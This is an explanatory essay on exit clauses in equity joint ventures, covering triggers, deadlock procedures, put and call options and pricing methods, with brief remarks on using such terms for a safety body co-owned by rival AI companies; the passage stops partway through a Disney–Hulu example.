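# Exit, Buyout and Dissolution Terms in Equity Joint Ventures, and Their Use in a Safety Body Shared by Rival AI Companies

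## What an equity joint venture is and what an exit clause contains

An equity joint venture is a separate company in which two or more independent firms, called partners, hold shares. The partners contribute money, equipment, staff or technology in exchange for their shares, and continue to run their own businesses. For example, Xerox and Fuji Photo Film founded Fuji Xerox in the 1960s to get Xerox into the Japanese market. A joint venture can sign contracts, borrow and go to court in its own name, and if it fails, the partners normally lose only what they put in.

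The partners choose the company's board of directors. In a 50:50 venture, where two partners each hold half the shares, each usually picks half the board. Company law sets default rules for most other things, but these rarely suit two firms that both want a say. The partners therefore also sign a shareholders' agreement, a contract among themselves about control, funding and exit. According to *An Analysis of Shareholder Agreements* (Chemla, Habib and Ljungqvist, 2004), these agreements usually require every partner's consent for big decisions, such as paying a dividend or issuing shares. The partners also usually promise not to compete with the company, and not to sell their shares unless all the others agree in writing. Exit terms are largely exceptions to that ban on selling.

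Rival AI companies could use the same legal form to jointly own a safety body that does research, testing or standard-setting for all of them. Commercial partners generally write exit terms that let them part cheaply. Those terms may be the wrong ones to copy for a safety body, because it might remain valuable to people who don't own it long after its owners have lost interest.

### How it differs from an alliance and from a merger

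*The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances* (Sampson, 2004) compares equity joint ventures with "pooling contracts", under which firms combine their efforts without creating a new company. Ramtron and Fujitsu developed ferroelectric technologies together under such a contract, and each managed the work at its own site. Control is more centralised in a joint venture. SICPA Industries and Flex Products, for example, ran theirs through a committee with equal numbers from each side, which could assign work only by unanimous vote.

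Ownership of the assets matters most for exit. In an equity joint venture, the partners' contributions can become the legal property of the company until it dissolves. Staff may also move to the venture. Sumitomo Metal Industries agreed not to recall the employees it had sent to its venture with Read-Rite, a maker of disk-drive parts, unless both the venture's president and the employee consented. A firm that wants to leave a joint venture therefore holds shares in it, rather than the laboratory and engineers it would have kept under a pooling contract.

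Across 464 research alliances in the telecommunications equipment industry, Sampson found that firms lost more of the benefit of collaborating, measured in new technology, when they chose too much bureaucracy than when they chose too little protection against each other. She concludes that a plain contract is more efficient than an equity joint venture in all but extreme cases.

A merger removes the question of exit because it leaves only one owner. Hennart (1988), in *A transaction costs theory of equity joint ventures*, gives two reasons why firms form joint ventures instead of buying each other. Sometimes the efficient size of a plant is bigger than any one partner needs, so owning all of it would be wasteful. In other cases, each firm has something the other wants, such as know-how, that it cannot easily sell separately, and buying the entire firm to get it would bring a large and unwanted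 management job. In both cases, the partners remain separate firms whose interests may diverge.

### Why leaving is hard without a clause

Unlike a shareholder in a listed company, a partner in a joint venture has no public market in which to sell its shares. Rock and Wachter (2000), in *Waiting for the Omelette to Set*, examine companies with few shareholders and no public trading. Their main examples are family firms and Silicon Valley start-ups, but the description also fits most joint ventures. Under standard American corporate law, a shareholder in such a company has no general right to make the company buy back its shares. Dissolving the company requires a board resolution and the votes of a majority of the shares. A majority owner can therefore dissolve the company, but a minority owner or a partner in a 50:50 venture cannot do so alone. In an ordinary partnership, by contrast, the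 traditional rules allow any partner to dissolve the partnership at any time.

Even a partner who is free to sell may find no one willing to pay much. Rock and Wachter use the term "match-specific" for assets that are worth a good deal to the people in a venture but little to anyone else, such as a half-developed product or a team trained around two firms' methods. Their title compares such assets to an unfinished omelette, because the cook knows what the broken eggs will become but nobody else wants to buy them at that stage.

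That usually leaves the other partner as the buyer. Consultants call the partner better placed to own the whole business its natural buyer. That partner may have more money, own the site or supply the technology. *Joint Venture Exits* (2022), a review of 81 venture agreements by the consultancy Ankura, describes Sumitomo as the natural buyer of a chemicals venture with Trinseo because the plant stood on Sumitomo's land and was run as part of its other operations there. Trinseo eventually sold to Sumitomo.

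A sole buyer can bid low, but it may also have to overpay to end a deadlock. Ankura describes a 50:50 media venture in India whose two partners had promised to offer certain services in the country only through it. The business needed money, but the Indian partner would neither invest nor approve the investments that others proposed. It also turned down a fair offer for its half. The foreign partner eventually paid 40% above fair market value to regain its freedom to operate in India.

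### The four parts of an exit clause

The name "exit clause" covers several terms that lawyers put in different parts of an agreement, under headings such as share transfers, default and termination. Pyle (2022), in *All Joint Ventures Come to an End*, advises partners to negotiate these terms in a separate four-column chart, whose columns are a good guide to what a complete clause needs.

- **The trigger** is the event that gives a partner the right to start leaving. It might be the other partner's bankruptcy, or a deadlock (a lasting failure to agree on something that needs joint consent). Some agreements require no event at all.
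- **The mechanism** is what the partner may then do. It may hold a put option, which makes the other partner buy its shares, or a call option, which makes the other partner sell. Under a shotgun clause one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. Other agreements let the partner close the company or look for an outside buyer.
- **The price** needs a method, because no market supplies one. The partners can fix a formula in advance or send for appraisers when the time comes.
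- **The surviving obligations** are the duties that outlast the shareholding, such as technology licences, supply contracts and limits on competing.

Partners can easily neglect the obligations that survive an exit, but in some ventures the business's survival depends on them. Airbus and the state arms company Saudi Arabian Military Industries set up a venture to maintain military aircraft in Saudi Arabia. Ankura points out that the venture might lack critical know-how if Airbus left, and might struggle to win work from the Saudi military if the Saudi company left. Transferring the shares from one partner to the other would not solve either problem.

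Exit terms can also affect a partner's business outside the venture. Under the Fuji Xerox agreements, if a third party took over Xerox, Xerox would lose some of its say in the venture and, for several years, the use of important patents and trademarks in Asia. When Xerox fell into financial distress and needed a buyer, those terms made it less attractive to everyone except Fuji.

The contract between General Motors and Fiat over the carmaker Fiat Auto, which Chemla and colleagues summarise, is a fairly clear example of how the parts of an exit clause fit together. Fiat held 80% of the shares and General Motors 20%. The only trigger was the date. Fiat could act without giving a reason from 42 months after signing until nine years after. The mechanism was a put option, which would have required General Motors to buy Fiat's 80% if Fiat exercised it. If the two could not agree on a price, at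 least two and possibly four investment banks would value the company independently.

### Rights over a sale to an outsider

If one partner sells its stake to a third party, the other may end up sharing the company with a stranger. Four rights deal with this problem.

A **right of first refusal** requires a partner that has received an outside offer to let the other partners buy at the same price before it accepts. A **right of first offer** lets the other partners bid before any outsider does. According to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, the seller may then take their offer or seek a better one on the market.

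A **tag-along right** lets a partner join a sale that another partner has arranged, so the buyer must also buy the joining partner's shares on the same terms. A **drag-along right** lets a selling partner force the others to sell to the same buyer on the same terms, so the buyer can get the whole company. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Joint ventures*, a law firm's guide, describes dragging as the majority's right and tagging as the minority's. A 50:50 venture has no majority, so the partners decide who gets each right purely by bargaining.

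Chemla and colleagues argue that tag-along and drag-along rights are both meant to stop a partner from using an outsider's arrival to increase its own share of the value. Without a tag-along right, one partner could demand payment from the others by threatening to sell to a buyer who would run the company badly. Without a drag-along right, a partner could block a good sale until the others paid it to agree.

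A right of first refusal can discourage outside buyers, because an outsider has little reason to spend months and legal fees on an offer that the existing partner can match. Ankura's *Running for the Exits* (2020), an earlier review that covered 67 agreements on this point, found that about three quarters allowed a partner to sell to an outsider at will, but 60% of ventures gave the other side a right of first refusal or first offer, more often first refusal.

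### One venture, four endings

Suppose a pump maker and a sensor maker each take half the shares in a new company that builds self-monitoring pumps for waterworks. The factory stands on the pump maker's land, and the sensor maker supplies the software. Some years later, the sensor maker wants to leave. The business is then worth $100 million to the pump maker, $80 million to the sensor maker and $70 million to the best outside bidder. If its assets were sold separately and its debts paid, $30 million would be left.

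**Buyout by a partner.** The pump maker buys the sensor maker's half, and the business carries on with one owner. If an appraiser values the company at $80 million, the pump maker pays $40 million for a half share that is worth $50 million to it. About two thirds of joint ventures end this way, by Ankura's count.

**Sale to an outsider.** The sensor maker finds a bidder who will pay $35 million for its half. If the sale goes through, the business continues and the pump maker has a new partner. With a drag-along right, the sensor maker could instead force the pump maker to sell too, and the bidder would buy the whole company for $70 million. The pump maker would object, since it would receive $35 million for a half it values at $50 million. If it has a right of first refusal that covers the sale, it will match the offer, and the sale becomes a buyout. A bidder who expects this will probably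 not bid.

**Dissolution.** The company stops trading, pays its debts and divides what remains, $15 million to each partner. Nobody keeps the business, though the pump maker might buy the machines at the closing sale and start again alone. Rock and Wachter expect a similar result from a forced sale, with either the insider with the most money taking the assets or outsiders buying them cheaply.

**Agreed expiry.** The partners set an end date when they signed, perhaps ten years out, and they do not renew. The agreement also has to specify what happens on that date, including who gets what. In this example, it might give the factory to the pump maker and return the software to the sensor maker, after which each could sell to the old customers independently. Under other contracts, the company continues to operate. Once the put option and related rights in the Fiat Auto contract had expired,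 General Motors could demand that Fiat list the company on a stock exchange.

### Protection from the trap, or a promise to stay

In 1977 the legal scholars John Hetherington and Michael Dooley argued that companies with a handful of owners are in effect partnerships, and that the law should let their shareholders leave as easily as partners can. They had in mind a real problem, in which a majority owner falls out with a minority owner, dismisses him, pays no dividends, and waits for him to sell at whatever price the majority owner offers. A partner who can leave at a fair price is protected from this.

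Rock and Wachter think the remedy would destroy much of what makes such companies useful. In its second year, the pump venture has a half-designed product that could be sold only as scrap. If either partner could force a closure then, it could demand a larger share of the profits for agreeing not to. Both partners can foresee this before signing, so each will hold back money and its best people. On this view, investing is sensible only because leaving is difficult. Rock and Wachter would have courts enforce the contract, stop a controlling owner from paying itself more than its share, and otherwise not intervene.

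Their argument seems stronger for joint ventures than for family firms, because the partners are companies with lawyers and can write themselves a way out if they want one. The trap remains, but the choice between the two dangers moves from the judge to the people drafting the agreement, who have to make it before they know which partner will want to leave. *The Exit Structure of Strategic Alliances* (Smith, 2005) examines how biotechnology firms make this choice. It notes that a right to leave at will could restrain a partner that misbehaves, but that a partner can also abuse it. Most of the agreements lock both sides in and allow only limited means of exit, and the firms rely instead on a joint board to check each other's conduct during the alliance.

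## When a partner may leave: triggers, lock-ups and deadlock

Even partners who want a venture to last have to let each other out in some circumstances, usually by agreeing on a list of triggers. The median agreement has seven, according to Ankura's *Dealmaker Briefing* (2022), which compares the exit terms of 81 joint ventures from around the world. BMW's Chinese venture with Brilliance Auto Group has 22, more than any other in the set. The most common triggers are breach of contract, insolvency, a change of control and deadlock.

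Ankura is a consultancy that sells advice on joint ventures, and its samples are not random. The 81 ventures are large, and smaller firms may write different contracts. Ankura's *At-Will Exit in JV Agreements* (2022) points out that partners negotiate most exits instead of following the agreement mechanically. The triggers still matter in those talks, because they determine what each side can do if the talks fail.

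### Leaving because something has happened

Under a breach trigger, if one partner seriously breaks the agreement, the other can generally sell its own shares or buy out the partner in breach. Only the innocent partner must have this right, because otherwise a partner that wanted to leave could do so by breaking the agreement.

Penalties for breach can be abused. According to *Joint Ventures 2025*, a law firm's guide to American practice (Bakar, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a partner that fails to put in money it owes may lose its votes, or the other partner may buy its shares at a discount. A rich partner can therefore profit from a poor one's default, and may press for a large contribution when it knows the other is short of cash.

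Insolvency triggers protect the solvent partner from sharing a company with the other's creditors, who will probably want to sell the shares quickly. The triggers also let the solvent partner buy when the other is least able to argue about the price. A broad definition of insolvency, such as one that covers any renegotiation of debts, makes this worse because a partner could lose its shares over a difficulty it would have survived.

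A change of control occurs when someone new takes over one of the partners. A ban on selling shares in the venture does not prevent this, because the partner still owns the same shares afterwards. Gomtsyan (2016), in *Rebalancing conflicts of interests in hybrid business forms*, a study of American company contracts, found that rights of first refusal and first offer often had the same gap, so drafters needed a separate call option to cover changes of control. A change-of-control trigger protects a partner from ending up in business with a competitor. But it also gives that partner some power over the other's affairs, since anyone bidding for the other company risks losing the venture. The Fuji Xerox agreements deterred Xerox's potential buyers in this way.

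Only 9% of Ankura's 81 agreements have triggers tied to performance. In a venture between Goodyear and Sumitomo, either partner could start an exit if the business failed to win 6% of the Japanese tyre market. Ankura would like to see more such terms, especially where a partner has promised to work in a market only through the venture and would otherwise be stuck with a failing business there. But a partner that supplies the product or runs the sales force could deliberately make the venture miss its target.

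Some agreements add triggers that neither partner controls, such as sanctions, a lost permit or a natural disaster. By contrast, either partner can cause a deadlock alone by continuing to vote no, but making deadlock a trigger also protects both from owning a company that cannot make decisions.

### Leaving for no stated reason

About 60% of the agreements (48) let at least one partner leave "at will", without any of these events. This protects a partner whose strategy has changed or who wants its money back, but it puts the partner left behind at risk. As Ankura notes, partners typically contribute technology and know-how as well as money, and it may be impossible to replace them fully. A partner with an unrestricted right to leave could therefore demand better terms when the venture depended on it most.

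Ankura's 2020 review of 67 agreements had found that about three quarters allowed a partner to sell to an outsider at will. The two reviews may have counted slightly different things, but the gap between them is a good reason to give neither figure much weight.

Very few partners can leave freely. Only one of the at-will exits (2%) had no conditions. Over half of the 48 agreements included a right of first refusal, 27% a right of first offer and 23% a tag-along right. Ankura rarely found a right of first refusal and a tag-along right together, probably because each deters outside buyers and the two together might deter all of them. By contrast, half of the agreements with a right of first offer also had a tag-along right, which lets a partner who cannot afford the other's shares leave at the same time.

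In almost a third of the 48 agreements, the partners' exit rights differ. Clorox owns 80% of the venture that makes Glad household products, and Procter & Gamble owns 20%. Only Clorox may sell to an outsider at will, but if it does, Procter & Gamble can sell its shares to the same buyer. Ankura suggests that Clorox had more bargaining power at signing and wanted to stay free to sell the Glad brand. In another venture, the multinational could sell only to the local partner, which could sell to anyone.

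### Lock-ups and other limits on transfer

A lock-up is a period in which no partner may sell its shares or leave. Lock-ups appear in 44% of the agreements that allow exit at will, or about a quarter of all 81 agreements, and their median length is five years. Ankura thinks many more ventures would benefit from a lock-up of two to five years. A departure would destroy the most value in the early years, when the venture is like Rock and Wachter's half-cooked omelette.

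In the contracts Gomtsyan read, many options to buy or sell similarly took effect only after the project had had some time to settle. He adds that early enthusiasm makes it easier for partners to commit themselves, and that deadlocks are unlikely then. Bakar and colleagues describe a similar delay for shotgun clauses, which partners often cannot use until the business has had a chance to grow.

A lock-up keeps a partner's shares in place but does not guarantee its effort. A partner that wants to leave in the second year of a five-year lock-up can still send its weaker engineers and vote against new spending. A five-year lock-up suits a factory because it covers the early years, when the venture is most fragile. The owners of an AI safety body might be most tempted to leave much later, at a time nobody can predict when signing the agreement.

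Other conditions depend on events instead of dates. One industrial venture let either partner leave at will only after the company had completed a certain number of projects and earned a specified return. Some agreements forbid an exit that would cause the venture to lose a licence. In 13% of the 48, a partner that sells must sell its whole stake, which stops the number of owners from growing as partners sell parts of their stakes.

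### The contracts of 289 American companies

Gomtsyan's study is a useful check on Ankura's figures because he describes how he chose his contracts. He studied limited liability companies, an American form whose owners, called members, can replace almost all of the legal default rules with a contract called an operating agreement. He found agreements for 887 such companies in annual reports filed with the US securities regulator in 2012. He kept the 289 companies that were formed in Delaware, had no publicly traded shares and had at least two independent members. He read all 289 agreements and coded each against 84 questions.

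Most of these companies were subsidiaries or joint ventures of listed corporations, and 168 had exactly two members. They are also unrepresentative of American business as a whole. Over 46% were in finance or real estate, and *Investor Rights in Non-Listed LLCs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), his own summary of a companion study, cautions that these were large firms that probably had professional advice.

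Delaware's default rules make leaving hard. A member cannot resign before the company is dissolved, and a buyer of its stake becomes a full member only if the other members consent. More than 86% of the two-member companies kept the consent rule. About 43% gave members a right of first refusal or first offer, often in place of the consent rule.

Of the 289 agreements, 170 contained a put option, a call option or a shotgun clause. Minority owners could typically use their put options at any time, while call options usually required a cause, such as deadlock, a breach or a failure to invest. This difference makes sense because a call option takes shares from an owner who may want to stay, so that owner will want it limited to specific events. A put option protects a minority owner from being trapped, which it would do poorly if the owner first had to prove wrongdoing.

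A member had the right to dissolve the company, either after a deadlock or default or at will, in 13.3% of the two-member companies and 8.9% of those with three to ten members, but in only one of the 59 larger ones. Ankura's *Who's in Charge?* (2020) reports a similar pattern for exit on deadlock, which appears in 27% of 50:50 ventures and 28% of unequal two-partner ventures, but in only 9% of ventures with more partners. A safety body owned by several AI companies would belong to this last group, so it would have fewer commercial models to follow.

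*Private Ordering of Exit in Limited Liability Companies* (Gomtsian, 2016), an article from the same research, suggests that many agreements contain little about exit because partners tend to focus on the economics of a new business and deal with only the most obvious questions of control, such as who owns how much and who votes.

### When a disagreement counts as a deadlock

Most disagreements inside a joint venture should never reach the exit clause. The first filter is the list of reserved matters, the decisions that need every partner's consent. *Who's in Charge?* examined 38 common decisions in the agreements of thirty 50:50 ventures. All thirty required both partners to approve changes to the agreement, and 87% explicitly required both to approve a new partner. According to *Deadlock Provisions in Equity Joint Venture Agreements* (Scherer, 2018), a typical list includes the business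 plan, the annual budget, the use of profits, the appointment of managers, new capital and mergers. Ankura found that 61% of the agreements it analysed had no rule for decisions they did not list, even though a sentence giving those decisions to the venture's managers would prevent many disputes.

The second filter is the definition of a deadlock. Scherer's master's dissertation sets out model clauses for a 50:50 venture between a German and a South African company. The broadest treats any tied vote as a deadlock, so even a minor disagreement, such as one over office furniture, could in theory end the company. A narrower version requires the matter to be worth at least €500,000 or to be "substantial, structural and beyond the day-to-day". The monetary threshold is easy to check, but the partners may disagree about whether a matter fits the quoted description.

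The partners can also agree on a fixed list of deadlock matters when they sign, or either partner can declare a matter important in writing before they discuss it. Scherer thinks an early declaration may help them settle, because the other side learns what is at stake and has time to prepare.

The definition of deadlock also includes timing. Under the model clauses, the partners can require a proposal to fail at two meetings in a row, and a missing budget counts only after the first three months of the business year. In *To Shoot or not to Shoot*, Gardot (2019), a senior lawyer at Airbus, recommends a backstop date after which any unresolved matter automatically becomes a deadlock, so that a partner that benefits from the delay cannot keep denying that a deadlock exists. She also advises partners to define deadlock by objective facts and keep it separate from who is to blame.

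### The steps before exit

After a deadlock, agreements usually provide for talks between the partners before anyone else decides. A cooling-off period, 14 days in Scherer's model, lets the partners consult colleagues and look for a compromise without penalty. In the next step, called escalation, the dispute can go to the partners' chief executives for 28 days and, if they fail, to the heads of the partners' parent companies for another 28. Escalation works partly because managers would rather settle a dispute than face the embarrassment of telling their superiors they could not. The superiors may also see the matter more calmly.

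In mediation, a neutral person helps the partners negotiate but cannot impose a result. Scherer's model allows 42 days for it. He advises against making it the last step because either side can walk away at any point. If the partners went through cooling-off, escalation and mediation one after another, they would spend 112 days before anyone could force an outcome.

Few of the thirty 50:50 agreements that Ankura reviewed contain anything like the full sequence.

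| Term for dealing with deadlock | Share of thirty 50:50 agreements |
|---|---|
| Escalation to more senior executives | 80% |
| Binding arbitration | 57% |
| Last year's budget continues | 30% |
| Exit or termination of the venture | 27% |
| Mediation | 17% |

Ankura may be right that these figures suggest many partners are badly prepared, but some may have left out exit terms on purpose. Scherer notes that partners without any procedure will usually come under economic pressure to agree sooner or later, though the business may suffer badly in the meantime. *At-Will Exit in JV Agreements* itself says that well-drafted terms can make leaving harder and so encourage partners to resolve disputes.

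### Which disputes an outsider can settle

If talks fail, the agreement may refer the decision to an arbitrator, who holds a private hearing and gives a binding ruling, or to an expert in the subject. This works best when the answer does not depend on what either partner wants. An accountant can value shares, and a market researcher could determine whether the Goodyear venture had reached 6% of the market. One large 50:50 aerospace and defence venture added an independent director to its board whose only power was to decide whether a new business opportunity fell within the venture's agreed scope. The partners had argued about that scope while negotiating the deal.

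Outsiders are much less useful when the partners want different things. Suppose one partner wants to build a second factory and the other wants to pay a dividend. An engineer can estimate what the factory would cost, but not how much risk either partner ought to take. Outsiders are similarly limited when the partners disagree over who should be chief executive. Gardot finds that sending disputes to courts, arbitrators or experts is usually expensive, and often ineffective when the business needs an answer quickly.

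Budget disputes fall in between, because they involve business judgement but the partners' positions often differ only by an amount of money. "Baseball" arbitration suits these disputes. Each partner submits a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one unchanged, so a partner that asks for too much will probably lose. Only one of Ankura's thirty agreements used this method. Bakar and colleagues note that an agreement may specify which deadlocks go to an arbitrator or a mediator and which go to another mechanism.

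### Casting votes, old budgets and the last step

A casting vote settles a deadlock inside the company. In one biofuels venture, a partner contributing substantial local assets would join only if it had extra votes on key planning and funding decisions for those assets. A chemicals venture in the Middle East gives the casting vote to the board chair, whom the partners take turns appointing each year. The vote covers only mid-sized matters, such as capital projects worth $1 million to $3 million. Each partner has a reason to use the vote moderately, because the other will soon hold it.

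Partners can also give the deciding vote to a trusted third party, who holds a small stake and usually sits on the board. Gardot calls this a "swingman" clause. It can apply to every deadlock or only to a particular kind.

A clause that lets last year's budget continue, sometimes with an increase for inflation, keeps the staff paid and the business running while the partners argue, but it does not settle the dispute. It favours whichever partner wants less change, since that partner gets roughly what it wants by refusing to agree. When costs are rising quickly, last year's budget amounts to a cut. An AI safety body with such a clause could keep testing models during a dispute between its owners, but perhaps not on the scale that newer models required.

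Exit is the last step in resolving a deadlock. Depending on the agreement, one partner buys the other out, perhaps through a shotgun clause, or the partners sell or close the company. If the agreement provides no exit, courts in some places may order the company dissolved.

Scherer and Gardot disagree about how this step should begin. Scherer would let escalation start automatically but require a partner to give written notice before any exit, because he sees no advantage in the partners giving up the chance to decide whether they want to part. Gardot worries that neither will want to move first, leaving the company paralysed, so she recommends deadlines and compulsory exit terms. Her approach makes more sense for a business that loses money every month the dispute continues. But if the venture is worth keeping, an automatic exit could end it over a quarrel the partners would eventually have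 settled.

### Manufactured deadlock

A deadlock clause gives a partner that wants to leave a reason to create a deadlock. In the pump venture, the sensor maker wants to sell its half. An outsider would pay at most $35 million, and the pump maker's right of first refusal discourages bidders. Suppose the agreement also lets either partner, after a deadlock, make the other buy its half at an appraiser's price, which would be $40 million. The sensor maker could vote against the budget at two meetings, sit through sixteen weeks of talks and collect at least $5 million more than an outsider would pay.

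The pump maker might not mind, since the half is worth $50 million to it. But if it cannot raise $40 million, the sensor maker has a powerful threat, which it could offer to drop in return for a larger share of the profits. Gomtsyan thinks the companies he studied tended to resolve deadlocks with call options rather than put options because a put option would let a partner create an artificial deadlock and gain a bargaining advantage over one too short of money to buy.

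Call options have a similar problem when the richer partner exercises them. The pump maker could wait for a bad year, when an appraiser would value the company at only $60 million, then provoke a deadlock and buy the sensor maker's half for $30 million. Gomtsyan notes that shotgun clauses are open to the same tactic. A partner may trigger the clause because it knows that the other lacks the money to buy, or is barred from buying by competition rules or limits on foreign investment.

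The easiest defence is to let fewer disputes lead to exit. A list of serious matters or a high financial threshold stops a partner from using a trivial quarrel to force an exit. Gardot would also rule out the shotgun clause until the venture has finished its early development, after which the partners' investments are less critical. A continuing budget helps too, because a partner can no longer stop the business from operating by voting against new spending, which makes its threat much weaker.

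Boycotts need a separate rule, because a partner can block decisions by staying away from meetings that need both partners present. If the agreement treats repeated absence as a deadlock, the absent partner may get the exit it wanted. Scherer prefers a rule that a second meeting with the same agenda can decide even if one partner stays away, so the boycotter has to return or lose the vote. Many partners refuse to accept this, because the one who attends could then pass anything on the agenda alone. The invitation to the second meeting should at least state that risk clearly. Under another of his model clauses, there is no deadlock if the person who made the proposal failed to attend, so a partner cannot create a deadlock by raising an issue and then skipping the meeting.

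Drafters can also make a manufactured exit less profitable. The options Gomtsyan lists are a minimum price, more time for the weaker partner to find money, and a duty to make offers in good faith. But a minimum price requires someone to value the company, extra time prolongs the paralysis, and a dispute over good faith may have to go before a court or an arbitrator.

It is very hard to write a clause that detects bad motives, because a refusal to approve the budget looks much the same whether the partner thinks the plan is bad or simply wants to leave. Gardot's advice to define deadlock without reference to blame keeps the procedure quick, but it gives a partner that provokes a deadlock the same rights as one that honestly disagrees. Asking who caused the deadlock would bring back the slow argument the clause was meant to avoid.

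Some legal systems offer a remedy after the event. In France, a minority shareholder abuses its position if it blocks a measure critical to the company's survival, harms the company by doing so, and favours its own interests at the expense of the majority. A court can award damages and appoint someone to vote in the shareholder's place at a new meeting. A partner that vetoes an emergency injection of capital might meet this test. One that votes down an ordinary expansion plan to cause a deadlock probably would not, since the company could survive without the expansion.

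## Put and call options, and how the price is set

A put option (the right to sell one's stake to the other partner) or a call option (the right to buy the other partner's stake) lets one partner complete an exit without the other's consent. The agreement has to say when the holder may exercise the option. Some options can be exercised only after a trigger such as a breach, and others only between two set dates.

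Schoenherr's *Joint Venture Exit Clauses* (2023), a law firm's guide, calls put and call options the most frequently used exit clauses. That seems to conflict with Ankura's finding that only 5% of agreements with at-will exit use a put, a call or a shotgun clause for that purpose. But Ankura adds that puts and calls often appear where a partner has defaulted or changed owners. Gomtsyan counted these terms regardless of their trigger and found them in more than half of his American contracts. The partners in Ankura's large ventures seem to accept options mainly as a remedy when something has gone wrong.

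Partners often bargain hardest over the terms for selling a stake to an outsider. Pyle warns that these terms may matter less than clients think, because most ventures between operating companies end with one partner buying out the other.

### What each option is worth

Suppose a formula in the agreement values a 50:50 venture at $80 million, so each half is priced at $40 million. If the business is really worth $120 million, a partner with a call option can buy the other partner's half, worth $60 million, for $40 million and gain $20 million at the other's expense. If the business is worth only $50 million, a partner with a put option can sell its half, worth $25 million, to the other partner for $40 million and gain $15 million at the other's expense.

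Let V be the true value of the whole business and K the option price for half of it. Holders don't exercise an option at a loss, so the call pays the larger of V/2 − K and zero, and the put pays the larger of K − V/2 and zero. If K is $40 million and the partners think at signing that V is equally likely to be $120 million or $50 million, the call is worth $10 million on average and the put $7.5 million. A partner that grants an option and gets nothing in return gives that value away.

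All of these gains come from the gap between the formula price and the true value of the shares. If the two were always equal, neither option would make its holder richer. A put would still let its holder choose when to turn its shares into cash, and a call would let its holder choose when to take sole control.

Partners sometimes combine the two options, with the same firm as buyer under both. For example, the buyer may hold a call over the seller's half at $40 million, while the seller holds a put at the same price. If the business is worth $120 million, the buyer exercises its call, and if it is worth $50 million, the seller exercises its put. Either way, the buyer pays $40 million and ends up owning the whole company. In effect, the partners agreed to a delayed acquisition when they signed. From then on, the buyer takes all the gains and losses in the value of the seller's half, so the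 seller has little financial reason to improve the business.

A gap between the put and call prices makes a sale less certain. If the put price is $35 million and the call price is $45 million, neither partner gains by exercising its option while half the business is worth something in between. Pricing both options at market value on the day of exercise also reduces the incentive to force a sale, because neither partner can profit from an outdated price. Either partner can still force one, so the venture lasts only as long as both prefer it to a buyout.

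### A joint venture as an option to acquire

Some firms enter a joint venture hoping to buy all of it later. The management scholar Bruce Kogut argued in *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991) that this makes sense in an uncertain market. A firm can pay for part of a business, learn how it works, and buy the rest if demand grows. If demand disappoints, the firm can delay the purchase, having risked less than the price of the whole company.

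On this view, good news should lead to acquisitions more often than bad news leads to closures, because an option that is not worth exercising today may be worth exercising later. Kogut tested this on 92 manufacturing ventures and found that unexpected growth in a venture's market made an acquisition more likely, while an unexpected shortfall had no effect on the likelihood of dissolution. This fits his argument well, though partners might also put off closing a weak venture because closing it is expensive.

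Kogut's option to acquire can exist without a call clause in the contract. A company with no call option can still offer to buy its partner's stake, but the partner will have seen the same growth and can ask for more. In the pump venture from earlier, half the business was worth $50 million to the pump maker and $40 million to the sensor maker. A call at $40 million would give the pump maker the entire $10 million difference, which it would otherwise have to bargain over.

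The Russian internet company Yandex negotiated a call option when it restructured its ventures with Uber in 2021. According to RTTNews' *Yandex to Acquire Uber's Interest in Eats, Lavka, Delivery and Self-Driving Businesses*, Yandex paid $1 billion for full ownership of several businesses and a larger share of the ride-hailing company. The option let Yandex buy Uber's remaining 29% of that company at any time in the next two years, at a price that started at $1.8 billion and rose over the period.

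Russia invaded Ukraine five months later, and Uber reportedly wanted to leave sooner. Yandex never exercised the option. In April 2023 it bought the stake for $702.5 million under a new agreement that replaced the option, according to a company statement carried by Finance Director Europe. This was about 39% of the original option price. On the reported terms, Uber had granted a call but held no put, so Yandex had no obligation to pay $1.8 billion once the stake was worth less. A matching put would have protected Uber, at least contractually.

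### Four ways to fix the price

**A fixed sum** is the simplest price, and the partners can hardly dispute it, but it is a guess at what the business will be worth. The holder of the option can profit from a wrong guess without manipulating anything, by waiting until the price is far enough from the true value and then exercising the option. A scheduled increase, like Yandex's, helps only if the business grows roughly as the partners expected.

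**A formula** keeps the price closer to current results. Suppose the agreement values the business at eight times last year's profit. Every $1 million of profit moved out of that year then lowers the price of a half share by $4 million. If the partner that runs the business also holds the call, it could lower the profit by delaying deliveries until January, bringing forward repairs, or charging the venture more for parts from the partner's own factories. A partner with a put would try to raise the profit, perhaps by cutting research and training whose benefits come later. If the formula uses average profit over three years, moving $1 million changes the price by only about $1.3 million, but the price also responds more slowly to real changes in the business.

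Earnings formulas also fail when a venture isn't meant to make money. An AI safety body that charged its owners only the cost of its work would have no earnings, so a price set at eight times earnings would be zero, however useful its research might be.

**An independent appraisal** can account for things a formula misses, including future products, but it takes longer, and the agreement should tell the appraiser which kind of value to estimate. Half of the pump business costs $50 million if "value" means value to the pump maker, $40 million if it means value to the sensor maker, and $35 million if it means value to an outsider. The agreement should also say whether a half share is worth less than half the company because its owner can't control the business alone.

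Each partner will probably choose an appraiser likely to favor it, and the partner that manages the venture usually supplies the forecasts. If the agreement averages two appraisals, a seller whose appraiser adds $10 million to the value of its half stake gets $5 million more. Baseball arbitration makes exaggeration riskier because the arbitrator must choose one of the two figures and can't average them.

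**A floor or a cap** limits how far an appraisal can move the price. A floor protects the seller if the business declines, and a cap protects the buyer if the business does unexpectedly well. The table applies each method to the earlier example, assuming the appraiser finds the true value.

| Price of half, in $ millions | Business worth 50 | Business worth 80 | Business worth 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
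| Fixed sum of 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Appraisal | 25 | 40 | 60 |
| Appraisal with a floor of 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Appraisal with a cap of 50 | 25 | 40 | 50 |

A price floor gives the seller a reason to exercise a put when the business is doing badly, and removes its interest in preventing further losses. If the price is capped, a buyer with a call will wait until the business is worth more than the cap, and a seller that expects this may hold back improvements until after the sale.

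### Disney, Comcast and Hulu

Disney's purchase of the streaming service Hulu shows how a matched put and call with a floor works. In 2019 Disney owned two thirds of Hulu, and Comcast owned the other third through NBCUniversal. That May, Disney announced that it would take full operational control immediately. In return, starting in January 2024, Comcast could require Disney to buy its share, and Disney could require Comcast to sell it. Independent experts would determine the fair market value, but Disney guaranteed a price that valued all of Hulu at no less than $27.5 billion.

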